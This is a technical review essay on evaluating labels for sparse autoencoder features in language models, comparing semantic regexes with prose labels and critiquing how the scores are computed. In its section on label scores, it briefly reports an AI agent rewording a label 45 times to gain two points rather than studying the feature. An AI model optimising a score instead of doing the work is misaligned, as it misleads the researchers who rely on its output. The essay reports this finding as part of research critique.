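The left side of the condition is the reconstruction error plus the penalty for one feature, and the right side is the penalty for $k$ separate features. With two active members, the condition requires a penalty per feature of at least $2\alpha^2$. With only one, the condition can never hold, which limits how much the theory can explain about ordinary text, where a token such as *dog* usually names only one kind of animal.

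The dictionaries nevertheless showed the predicted pattern. In families with a lower threshold, directions matched a parent feature better than the children's features. On families that Zhang and colleagues had not used to develop the measure, the correlations were -0.605 in layer 6 and -0.914 in layer 11, and they did not appear when family members were randomly swapped. This is good evidence that SAE dictionaries for text reflect WordNet families to some extent.

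The evidence that the general term has a single feature is weaker. Adding a family's direction to the model's activity made the category's name more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The researchers had originally planned to look at the single most active feature in each case, but they dropped this plan because the results depended mostly on the size of the family.

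### Labels with exceptions

General words in everyday English have gaps too. People rarely call a thumb a finger or a square a rectangle, because a more specific word is available. An absorbed feature is closer to this usage than to WordNet, where a square is always a rectangle. But English speakers largely agree on which specific words to use, whereas a feature's gaps depend on the SAE. For example, the feature for female words stopped covering *Lily* only when the SAE's dictionary grew from 300 features to 1,000.

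A label that contains a hypernym should list its known exceptions, as in "animals, except dogs". Semantic regexes have no "not", but they could have a separate slot for exceptions, which could also record which feature fires instead. In a large dictionary, many common animals may have their own features, and a label that listed them all would be hard to read.

As with the musician feature, finding the exceptions requires testing words that don't appear in the explainer's passages. WordNet could supply these words even if its categories make poor labels. For a feature labeled "animals", a program could look up the hyponyms of *animal*, run sentences containing each one through the model, and list those that don't activate the feature. The sentences would need to use ambiguous words in their animal sense, since an animal feature shouldn't be expected to respond to *crane* when it means the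 machine.

The model may still treat dogs as animals when the "animals" feature doesn't activate on them. Researchers can check this with a probe and by switching off the dog feature, as in the experiment with *short*. Without such checks, a researcher who switches off the "animals" feature to see how the model behaves without the concept could leave the concept intact for every dog. Chanin and colleagues worry about the same problem with features meant to detect bias or deception, where missed cases could matter a great deal.

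## How structured labels compare with plain-language labels in tests

Boggust and colleagues, who designed semantic regexes, seem to have run the only study that compares them directly with prose labels. They report that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose, but shorter and more consistent. Their results support the claims about length and consistency, but the claim about accuracy holds for only one of their six scores. On the other five, the better of two prose methods usually scored higher, sometimes by a lot.

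### What the comparison measured

They took 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 Small and did the same for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the labels and also scored them. It wrote prose labels by two common methods. Token-act-pair is based on OpenAI's original method for neurons, and max-acts is based on the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. The methods differ in what they show the explainer, as well as in the language it writes:

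| | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per feature | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Longest passage (tokens) | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| How activity appears | A number for every token | Marks on tokens above 60% of the maximum | Marks on tokens above 30% of the maximum |

The six scores test different things a label should do:

- Clarity: when the evaluator writes texts to fit the label, do they activate the feature more than random texts do?
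- Detection: can the evaluator tell from the label which passages activate the feature?
- Fuzzing: can it tell from the label whether the marked tokens are the active ones?
- Responsiveness: do passages that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't?
- Purity: are the feature's strongest activations reserved for passages that fit the label?
- Faithfulness: when researchers turn the feature up, does the model write text that fits the label?

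Clarity and responsiveness use a version of the Gini index,

$$G = 2\,\text{AUC} - 1$$

where AUC is the chance that a text of the right kind activates the feature more than a text of the other kind. A clarity of 0.70 therefore means that a text written to fit the label beats a random text about 85 percent of the time. Guessing gives 0 on this scale, but 0.5 on detection and fuzzing.

### The claim of parity

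These are the average scores for GPT-2, along with the gap between semantic regexes and max-acts for the two Gemma dictionaries:

| Score | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex | Gap, smaller Gemma dictionary | Gap, larger Gemma dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | -0.02 | +0.02 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | -0.07 | -0.06 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 | -0.09 | -0.06 |
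| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | -0.06 | -0.03 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | -0.19 | -0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | -0.11 | -0.12 |

Max-acts scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons. To support the claim of parity, Boggust and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, meaning that semantic regexes fall short by less than a chosen margin, here 5 percent. They showed this in five of the 18 comparisons: clarity on all three sets of features, detection on GPT-2, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma dictionary.

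Failing such a test doesn't prove semantic regexes are worse, because the data may be too noisy to tell. But noise can't explain the purity gaps. The GPT-2 gap is about ten times its standard error, going by the published standard deviations. The GPT-2 detection result looks borderline. The average detection gap is 6.4 points on Boggust and colleagues' results page, which covers more GPT-2 features than the paper's table.

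Semantic regexes did better against token-act-pair, scoring more than 0.2 higher on clarity for every set of features. They also scored higher on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 and the larger Gemma dictionary, but token-act-pair had higher purity on all three sets.

These scores would make sense if semantic regexes tend to be slightly too narrow. A narrow label does well on clarity because every text written to fit it will probably activate the feature. It does worse on detection because it misses some of the passages that activate the feature. Purity may drop more than responsiveness because it is measured by average precision, which depends on how many passages the evaluator accepts as a match, while responsiveness is measured by the Gini index, which doesn't. The labels could be narrow because of the grammar, or because the explainer saw only ten passages for semantic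 regexes, compared with 20 for max-acts. Rerunning the semantic regexes with 20 passages would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

Some details of the scoring also put semantic regexes at a disadvantage. In the fuzzing test, each method's own threshold determined which tokens were marked, so the evaluator judged max-acts labels on the most active tokens but semantic regexes on less active ones as well. The prompt for the clarity test gives `[:topic German Language:]` as an example of a semantic regex, though the grammar has no "topic" unit. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes misread the units, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from the models' difficulty with the notation.

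### A stronger explainer

If fluency is the problem, a more capable model should narrow the gap. Boggust and colleagues repeated five of the scores on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the score with the smaller model and then with the larger one:

| Score | Token-act-pair | Max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.69, 0.68 |
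| Detection | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.81 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Purity | 0.73, 0.84 | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.68, 0.74 |

The table doesn't quite support their conclusion that the choice of model makes no difference to how the methods compare. Token-act-pair improved far more than the other two, and with GPT-4o it was ahead of semantic regexes on every score except clarity. Semantic regexes gained on purity, but max-acts gained nearly as much, so the gap between them only shrank from 0.13 to 0.12. The gap in responsiveness grew from 0.04 to 0.07.

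The gap in faithfulness depends heavily on whether the test uses GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. The paper left faithfulness scores out of its GPT-4o comparison, but the results page includes them. With GPT-4o-mini, max-acts averaged 32 percent and semantic regexes 21 percent on GPT-2. With GPT-4o, both scores fell sharply and the order reversed, with max-acts at 6 percent and semantic regexes at 11 percent. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

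No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer explainer. *SAGE* (2025) used GPT-5, but only to write prose labels. Current models would probably make fewer grammatical mistakes in a semantic regex, but they would also write better prose, and the one available rerun gives no reason to expect structured labels to improve more.

### Length and repeatability

The median semantic regex was 41 characters long. The median for token-act-pair was 55, only 14 characters more, and the median for max-acts was 139. These counts include the notation, so `[:symbol on:]` counts as 13 characters although it names a two-letter word. Max-acts was the most accurate prose method and by far the wordiest, even though the model was prompted to write short and concise explanations.

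Boggust and colleagues tested consistency by labeling five GPT-2 features per layer five times each, using a different random sample of passages that activate the feature each time. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, token-act-pair labels 12.2 percent, and max-acts labels never. The greater consistency of semantic regexes is an advantage for anyone who wants a program to find duplicate features.

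But the test only counts exact matches. A label of 139 characters will almost never come out the same twice, even if its meaning hasn't changed. A fairer test would have someone judge whether two labels mean the same thing. Semantic regexes also changed about two-thirds of the time, and some of those changes must not affect the meaning either. The grammar allows several correct labels for one feature, and it doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes *Fruit*, so the explainer sometimes writes both spellings and sometimes one.

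Consistency alone doesn't make labels useful, since a method that labeled every feature "words" would be perfectly consistent. We also need to know how often different features get the same label. Boggust and colleagues don't report this for semantic regexes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured it for short labels that people had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in many different parts of the two models.

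The 82 percent figure probably wouldn't hold for a random sample of features. The most common labels in this collection are nearly all about singular and plural nouns and verbs, so it seems to contain many closely related features. Still, researchers noted differences among the "plural nouns" features that the label leaves out. One feature responds mainly in algebra, and another in several languages.

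Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because two features that are active on the same passages and have the same label must get the same score. McCann proposes a score that measures whether a label distinguishes a feature $f$ from a similar feature $g$. A judge sees one text that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$, and rates how well each fits the label of $f$. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher rating. A label that is equally true of both features would score about 0.5.

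A simpler proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would penalize the two Gemma features that both got `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, a match that Boggust and colleagues present as a success. Whether a shared label is good depends on whether the features do the same thing, which neither consistency nor this penalty measures.

### The user study

Labels are for people to read, and Boggust and colleagues also tested that. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and chose 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant saw three semantic regexes and three max-acts labels, for six different features. For each label they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score for a participant was

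$$\text{highest activation on the three phrases} - \text{activation on the near miss}$$

so a high score means that the participant knew where the feature's boundary lay. On average, participants did as well or better with the semantic regex on 9 of the 12 features.

One of these features responds to forms of the phrase "expected to". Its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. Relying on that detail, one participant wrote, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who doesn't know the meaning of the phrase "expected to", but it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, omits this misleading detail. Another feature responds to times followed by *p.m.* Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included *p.m.* in their phrases, but one reader of the prose label took it to mean any time in the evening and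 left *p.m.* out.

In two cases, prose labels did much better. One feature responds to days of the week, but responds strongly only within full sentences. The label `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word such as *Monday*, which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label included the detail that the days indicated specific events, and people who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Extra detail in the prose label helped people here, although it had misled them about "expected to".

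The study is small, with about six readers per label, and the paper gives no statistical test of the difference. If the two formats were equally good and there were no ties, a format chosen in advance would still come out ahead on at least 9 of 12 features about 7 percent of the time. The study is more convincing as a source of qualitative insight, which Boggust and colleagues say they wanted from it, than as a measurement.

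They also included only features for which both labels had a detection score above 75 percent, and then checked the labels by hand. This makes sense for a study of format, because a wrong label would mislead people in any language. But the result therefore gives no evidence about features that the grammar describes badly, such as those with exceptions. The check should also have removed misleading labels like `[:field musician:]`.

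The participants needed very little instruction, and they asked more questions about the prose labels than about the semantic regexes. This counts against Huang and colleagues' worry that readers would need special training to use a formal language. But all the participants worked with language models, and many had probably used ordinary regexes. People without a technical background might find the notation harder.

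### Whether deeper features are more abstract

Another claimed advantage is that researchers can read trends directly from the labels. For example, in later layers the number of units per label grows and labels shift from lexemes to fields. Sequences and alternations also become more common with depth, as single-unit labels become rarer.

The trend may well reflect a real difference between layers, since studies using other methods have also found more complex information in later layers. But the explainer chose the units, and it was instructed to choose a field only when the passages share no word. The passages could lack a shared word because the feature represents an abstract category, or because it responds to a mixture of things that the explainer covered with a broad phrase.

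A higher number of units is ambiguous in the same way. The label `[:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:]` describes a complex pattern. But Boggust and colleagues also give an example of a feature with no clear pattern, for which the explainer joined *by*, *last*, *then*, an opening parenthesis and other items into one long alternation. That label is also highly complex by their measure. If later layers contain more features without a clear pattern, the average would rise even if the clear features were no more complex than in earlier layers.

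As a control, similar to random tags for probes, researchers could give the explainer ten passages from ten unrelated features and count the units in the labels it writes. If it often chose fields and long alternations for these too, part of the trend might come from failed labels. Researchers could also measure how often the kind of unit changes between repeated labels for the same feature. It could change quite often, since the whole label changes about two times in three.

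### Linguistic categories or any restricted format

Even where semantic regexes do better, the comparison can't show that linguistics is the reason, because they differ from max-acts labels in several ways at once. They use a formal notation and sort patterns into strings, lexemes and fields, and their prompt puts more emphasis on simplicity. Their explainer also received half as many passages, with more tokens marked.

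In the user study, much of the benefit seems to come from simplicity. A prose label such as "forms of *expect* followed by *to*" would probably have prevented the mistake about "expected to" just as well. Two Neuronpedia methods already aim for this kind of prose label: *np_max-act* "forces concise explanations", and *np_token-act-pair-logits*, revised in May 2025, instructs the explainer to leave out padding such as "phrases related to". Boggust and colleagues tested neither method. Meng and colleagues' trained verbalizer also produces very short prose.

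The best comparison may need very little new data. Before each semantic regex, the explainer writes a short explanation in English, which the method then discards. In one example from the prompt, the explanation is that the word *for* activates the feature only in code, and the regex is `@{:context coding:}([:symbol for:])`. Scoring the discarded explanations alongside the regexes would change only the notation, because the model, the passages and the explainer's interpretation would stay the same.

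To test the categories themselves, researchers could give the units plainer names and see whether the linguistic terms help the explainer. They could also remove the lexeme unit, so the explainer had to list *expect*, *expects* and *expected* as separate strings. If accuracy and consistency stayed the same, the lexeme would be little more than a convenient abbreviation.

Other structured formats work without any theory of word meaning. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes attention heads with short computer programs. Researchers can replace a head with its program and see whether the model's behavior changes, and a substantial fraction of heads passed this kind of test. A semantic regex can't replace part of a model this way, because deciding what belongs to a field requires a language model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*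 uses rules about pairs of tokens and needs around 100 of them to describe most features well. More than a quarter of first-layer features also involve absence rules, where an earlier word stops the feature from having its usual effect. Such rules are hard to find by reading passages where a feature is active, so they would be missing from both semantic regexes and ordinary prose labels.

Free prose can also use linguistic terms where they fit. *SAGE* has an explainer test its guesses on new sentences before it settles on a label. *SAGE* labels one feature a "Terrestrial lexeme/morpheme detector" and adds that the whole word activates it strongly and some fragments of the word activate it less strongly. A semantic regex could name the lexeme but not the difference in strength. The testing probably contributes more to the labels than the choice of words does. Tests of another feature showed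 that code for locking shared data activates it but a sentence about a door lock doesn't.

A linguistic term can also make a wrong label sound precise. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose earlier prose label was about third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds to the word *Hates* in film titles.

### What label scores can measure

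All these comparisons rely on a language model as the judge, and a 2026 experiment raises doubts about what such a judge rewards. In a post on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of labels for 27 Gemma 2 2B features. One was EleutherAI's standard pipeline, and another was an agent that could test its guesses on new sentences and change the feature's activity. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. The third was a group of human interpretability researchers with similar tools. These are the average scores:

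| Who wrote the labels | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1 | 78.8 |

In 2023, OpenAI found the opposite for neurons, where GPT-4's explanations scored lower than people's. In the newer experiment, the experts wrote labels that covered weak activations, exceptions and effects on the output, which the scoring seems to penalize. For one feature, the pipeline's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the experts' label, which also mentioned *thus far* and *to date*, scored 59 percent. The newer result therefore doesn't necessarily show that models now understand features better than experts do.

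Accuracy alone does not easily explain this result. The longer label covers every case of *so far* that the short one does, so a careful reader should do at least as well with it on those passages. The evaluator may have accepted any passage with an ordinary *so* or *to*. In another case, the experts' label said that a feature anticipates words related to applications, and it scored 55 percent. The pipeline's label described the input instead and scored 85.5 percent, although Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts had found the real mechanism.

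They read the results as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling because some SAE features have no clean description. That may be part of the explanation, since all methods did worse on features that respond to many different tokens. But a ceiling doesn't explain why the experts scored so far below the other two. A simpler explanation is that the evaluator can't apply complicated labels. Some of the experts' labels may also have been worse than the experts believed, since the judgment that they were better relied on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had set themselves.

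Optimizing for the scores makes things worse. The agent spent one run rewording a label 45 times, trying to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It also rarely used its tool for studying a feature's effects on output, because describing those effects doesn't raise a label's score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and the pipeline.

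The lower purity of semantic regexes could come from an evaluator that struggles with the notation, even if people read it easily. But the scores also favor short and simple labels, which semantic regexes are designed to be.

Scores can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026) studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Passages that don't activate a feature carry 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for passages that do. A rule that only counts marks, given the number that inactive passages carry, was right 96.9 percent of the time, while the language models that had read the labels were right 83.8 percent of the time.

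The fuzzing scores of semantic regexes still have some value. Boggust and colleagues copied the pattern of marks from active passages to inactive ones, which should remove the clue given by the number of marks. Chen also found that one of the stored evaluators scored almost exactly the same without this clue, so it apparently hadn't relied on it. A score means little by itself, but a difference in scores between two kinds of label on the same passages can still be informative. Chen recommends checking that the score falls sharply when each feature gets another feature's label, but the semantic regex paper reports no such check.

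Average scores are also more reliable than scores for single features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that which passages were sampled accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in purity. When they drew a new sample, the ten features with the best detection scores ranked best again hardly more often than chance would predict. This random variation mostly cancels out over a thousand features, so it doesn't explain the purity gap between semantic regexes and prose, but it makes detection scores an unreliable way to pick individual features for a user study.

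Testing features against existing human annotations avoids the need for an evaluator. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They match groups of SAE features to annotated attributes, then compare pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If the match is right, the features for stripes should activate on the striped bird. Of the measures they tried, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

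A similar test for text could use pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Semantic regexes might have an advantage in this test that none of the six scores measures. For the label `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, a program with a list of word forms could generate sentences with *expects to*, *expected to* and *expects that*, run them through GPT-2 and compare the feature's activity with the label's predictions, without an evaluator having to interpret anything. A language model would have to write the sentences for prose labels and for any semantic regex that contains a field.

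## How imported categories can bias labels

A label with a good score predicts a feature's activity, but a label from another set of categories might have predicted it equally well. If so, the label depends partly on which categories the researcher started with. Studies that probe one model with several linguistic schemes suggest that this choice can also change a study's conclusions.

### One model, several schemes

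Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three schemes for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John bought a book", *John* is Arg0 (a numbered role) in PropBank, Agent (a general role) in VerbNet, and Buyer (a role specific to buying) in FrameNet. They applied all three schemes to the same English sentences, so differences in the text can't explain differences in the results.

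Their probe for a multilingual version of BERT read a weighted mix of the layers. If $h_\ell$ is a token's activation vector at layer $\ell$, the mix is

$$\bar{h} = \gamma \sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell$$

where the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. The probe learned separate weights for the verb and the noun, and larger weights show which layers it relied on:

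| Scheme | Roles in the English data | Accuracy | Main layers used for the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | The same as for grammatical relations |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | Lower layers that identify the word, and some grammatical ones |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | Lower layers that identify the word |

A researcher who used only PropBank would conclude that the relevant information about verbs is in the same layers as grammar, while one who used only FrameNet would place it in lower layers. Neither would find a reason in the accuracies to doubt their conclusion. FrameNet's design probably explains much of the difference, because a probe can't distinguish Buyer from some other role without information about the verb.

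In German, the PropBank results looked like the FrameNet ones. The German PropBank labels came from a corpus originally labeled with FrameNet, and they kept some of FrameNet's structure. So knowing which scheme a set of labels is named after isn't enough to fully predict what a probe will find.

But the scheme doesn't determine every result. For the noun, the probes relied mostly on the grammatical layers under all three schemes, and a result that holds across schemes is more likely to reflect the model. A researcher with only one scheme can look for a cause that doesn't depend on it. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), for example, argues that its main results should hold under other schemes because they follow from how the model calculates attention.

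No one seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on a current model. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared two schemes for sentence structure in 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* In a phrase like "has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies links *chased* directly to *room*, while the alternative scheme makes *has* the main word and connects to *room* through *from*. BERT fit Universal Dependencies better on average, by 3 points in the layer with the largest gap. The advantage exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese, but for Basque and Turkish, many layers fit the alternative better. Ordinary parsers learned both schemes about equally well, so the preference isn't simply due to the alternative being harder to learn. But its size varied with the shape of the sentence diagrams, which differs between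 the schemes.

A scheme can also omit a distinction that models make. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 newer models on questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" Universal Dependencies places the subject and verb of the embedded clause one step apart in all three. But probes trained on that scheme measured the shortest distance for *he ate*, a longer one for *him eat* and the longest for *him to eat*. This order appeared in every model, at most layers, although the differences were only about 5 to 20 percent of the usual distance. A theory of clause structure from Noam Chomsky's school of linguistics predicts the pattern, though other theories might too.

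The definition of a lexeme could affect feature labels in the same way. Li and Subramani's probes counted only inflected forms of a word as the same lexeme, while the lexeme unit in semantic regexes also covers derived words such as *ironically*. With the broader definition, the probes might find stronger or weaker evidence that models group words by lexeme. Running them with both definitions would show how much the case for lexeme labels depends on this choice.

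### Patterns that disappear in new text

A label can fit every example the explainer saw and still fail on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A sensible label for the top sentences from any one collection would be wrong for those from the other two.

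Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but the results suggest that a clear pattern in the top ten examples is weak evidence that a direction means anything.

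Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's sentence vectors are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the ten sentences differ from one collection to the next.

The explainer for semantic regexes also reads ten top passages. From the Quora questions alone, it could easily have written `[:field song title:]`. Ten examples seem sufficient when the category is this familiar, because the reader already knows what else belongs to it.

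Cunningham and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features predicted activity better than descriptions of random directions did. Researchers also usually take examples from more varied text. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, the top examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But even in a varied collection, the strongest examples could come mostly from one kind of text.

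A successful test can also hide gaps in a feature's coverage. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), SAE features in image models can accurately detect a concept they were not fitted to while covering only part of it. Features that correctly reject unfamiliar images may still miss many familiar ones they should accept. A test of a "color words" label would therefore need unfamiliar color words as well as unrelated words.

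### Effects that the label leaves out

Word categories usually describe the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in text about business and competition. When researchers amplify it, the model writes about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases like *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither "business competition" nor "war" would convey alone.

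They tested two ways to describe a feature by its effects. The cheaper one takes the feature's direction $v$ and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the model's final activation vector into token scores. An explainer model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method turns the feature up while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

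In the test of whether a description captured a feature's effects, the model wrote text with that feature turned up, then with each of two random features turned up. A judge model had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on outputs usually did better on this test, while those based on activating text did better at predicting the feature's activity. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence improved both results, by 6 to 10 percent for Gemma 2.

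Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma 2 features:

| How the descriptions compare | Share of features (%) |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41 |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23 |
| The output description is more general | 23 |
| They have no clear relation | 13 |

They included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

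This problem comes mainly from the evidence the explainer sees, and it affects free-prose labels too. A semantic regex could have one part for inputs and another for outputs, such as `[:field business:]` and `[:field war:]`. But a feature's effects don't always correspond to a set of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with features that are hard to express in tokens, such as one that tracks a word's position.

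Output descriptions also require careful editing of the model's activity. If researchers replace an activation vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, they also remove whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $D$ contains the decoder's directions, $z$ is the original list of coefficients and $z'$ is the edited list. Only the chosen change reaches the model, but it can still have an effect that doesn't occur naturally. In a case from earlier work, an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. An output label therefore needs testing at strengths the feature reaches in ordinary text.

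Output descriptions can even help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia had listed as never active and wrote prompts based on the tokens linked to each one. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream and 9 percent of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted only of a start-of-text marker and one other token, so the features may do little in normal text. But the "never active" listing clearly depended on the text collection as well as the features.

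### Features that change with the dictionary

A good vocabulary has limited use if the features themselves depend on arbitrary choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further.

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature holds information that the smaller SAE missed. In a comparison of two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features of the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature that responds to the phrase *make sure*.

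They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, a method that Levinson later built on. It split many features into parts that they could describe:

| Original feature | What its parts respond to |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
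| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Some of these parts resemble the components in componential analysis, but an initial letter would not be part of the meaning of *rugby* in any theory of word meaning. A label that listed only the semantic parts would hide the fact that others are not semantic. Even together, the parts account for only about 55 percent of the variation in the original directions.

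Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example of colored shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colors and three shapes, but each blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. A sparsity penalty can therefore favor a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features. Dictionary size thus partly determines whether a category label describes one feature or several, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

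*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. If a feature labeled "birds" appears in one training run but not in another, the label may still be accurate for the first run, but it would be risky to conclude that the model has a single unit for birds.

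Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best reply so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model's vectors are sparse combinations of a fixed set of features, and those features combine freely enough, no other equally efficient dictionary can describe the vectors exactly. A dictionary with fewer features would need at least twice as many active at once for some inputs. They also predict that larger SAEs will keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

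One study trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that represent a whole text as one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Some general features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones, which suggests that the gaps caused by absorption or splitting might sometimes close.

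These results count against the view that features are mostly arbitrary. But a feature of a whole text, such as "mentions tennis", may be more stable than a feature of a single token. A sensible compromise is to give category labels first to features that recur across several SAEs and treat the rest as provisional.

A feature's recurrence still doesn't show that training the language model produced it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with randomized weights. In several settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Those scores therefore can't be the evidence that trained models have meaningful features, though they may still have them.

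A likely explanation is that even random weights tend to give different tokens different vectors. An SAE could then find a feature for *red* that can be labeled accurately. Labels for exact strings, and perhaps some for lexemes, might therefore work well on an untrained model. Labels for semantic fields are harder to explain this way, because nothing in random weights would make *red* and *green* share a direction. Comparing how often each unit appears in labels for trained and untrained models would be a useful test of semantic regexes.

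### English categories in multilingual models

WordNet's categories come from English. The English word *blue*, for example, covers colors that Russian divides between two everyday words, *goluboy* for light blue and *siniy* for darker blue. A multilingual model might have a feature for each, and the label "blue" would fit both without distinguishing them. WordNets exist for other languages, but those that began as translations of the English one may inherit its divisions.

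Features carry over between languages to some extent, as Muchane and colleagues found with English and French. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the shared features hold more of the meaning. They took concepts such as "author" from several formal descriptions of academic conferences, and used a list of which concepts match across the descriptions. They ran an English text for each concept and its translation through Gemma 2 2B, and kept only the SAE features active in both languages.

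For short texts, the correlation between feature similarity and the known matches rose from 0.09 with English alone to 0.39 with English and French, and to 0.33 with English and Chinese. With longer texts, adding French raised it only from 0.18 to 0.20. The data included just 174 known matches. Repeating the test with an English paraphrase instead of the translation would help, since any second version of the text might filter out irrelevant features.

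The labels of the shared features are less encouraging. For "author", only three features remained after combining a longer English text with its Chinese translation. Their automatic labels mentioned the token *Sant*, numerical outputs and the token *N*. Either the labels were wrong, or the features helped match concepts for reasons unrelated to meaning.

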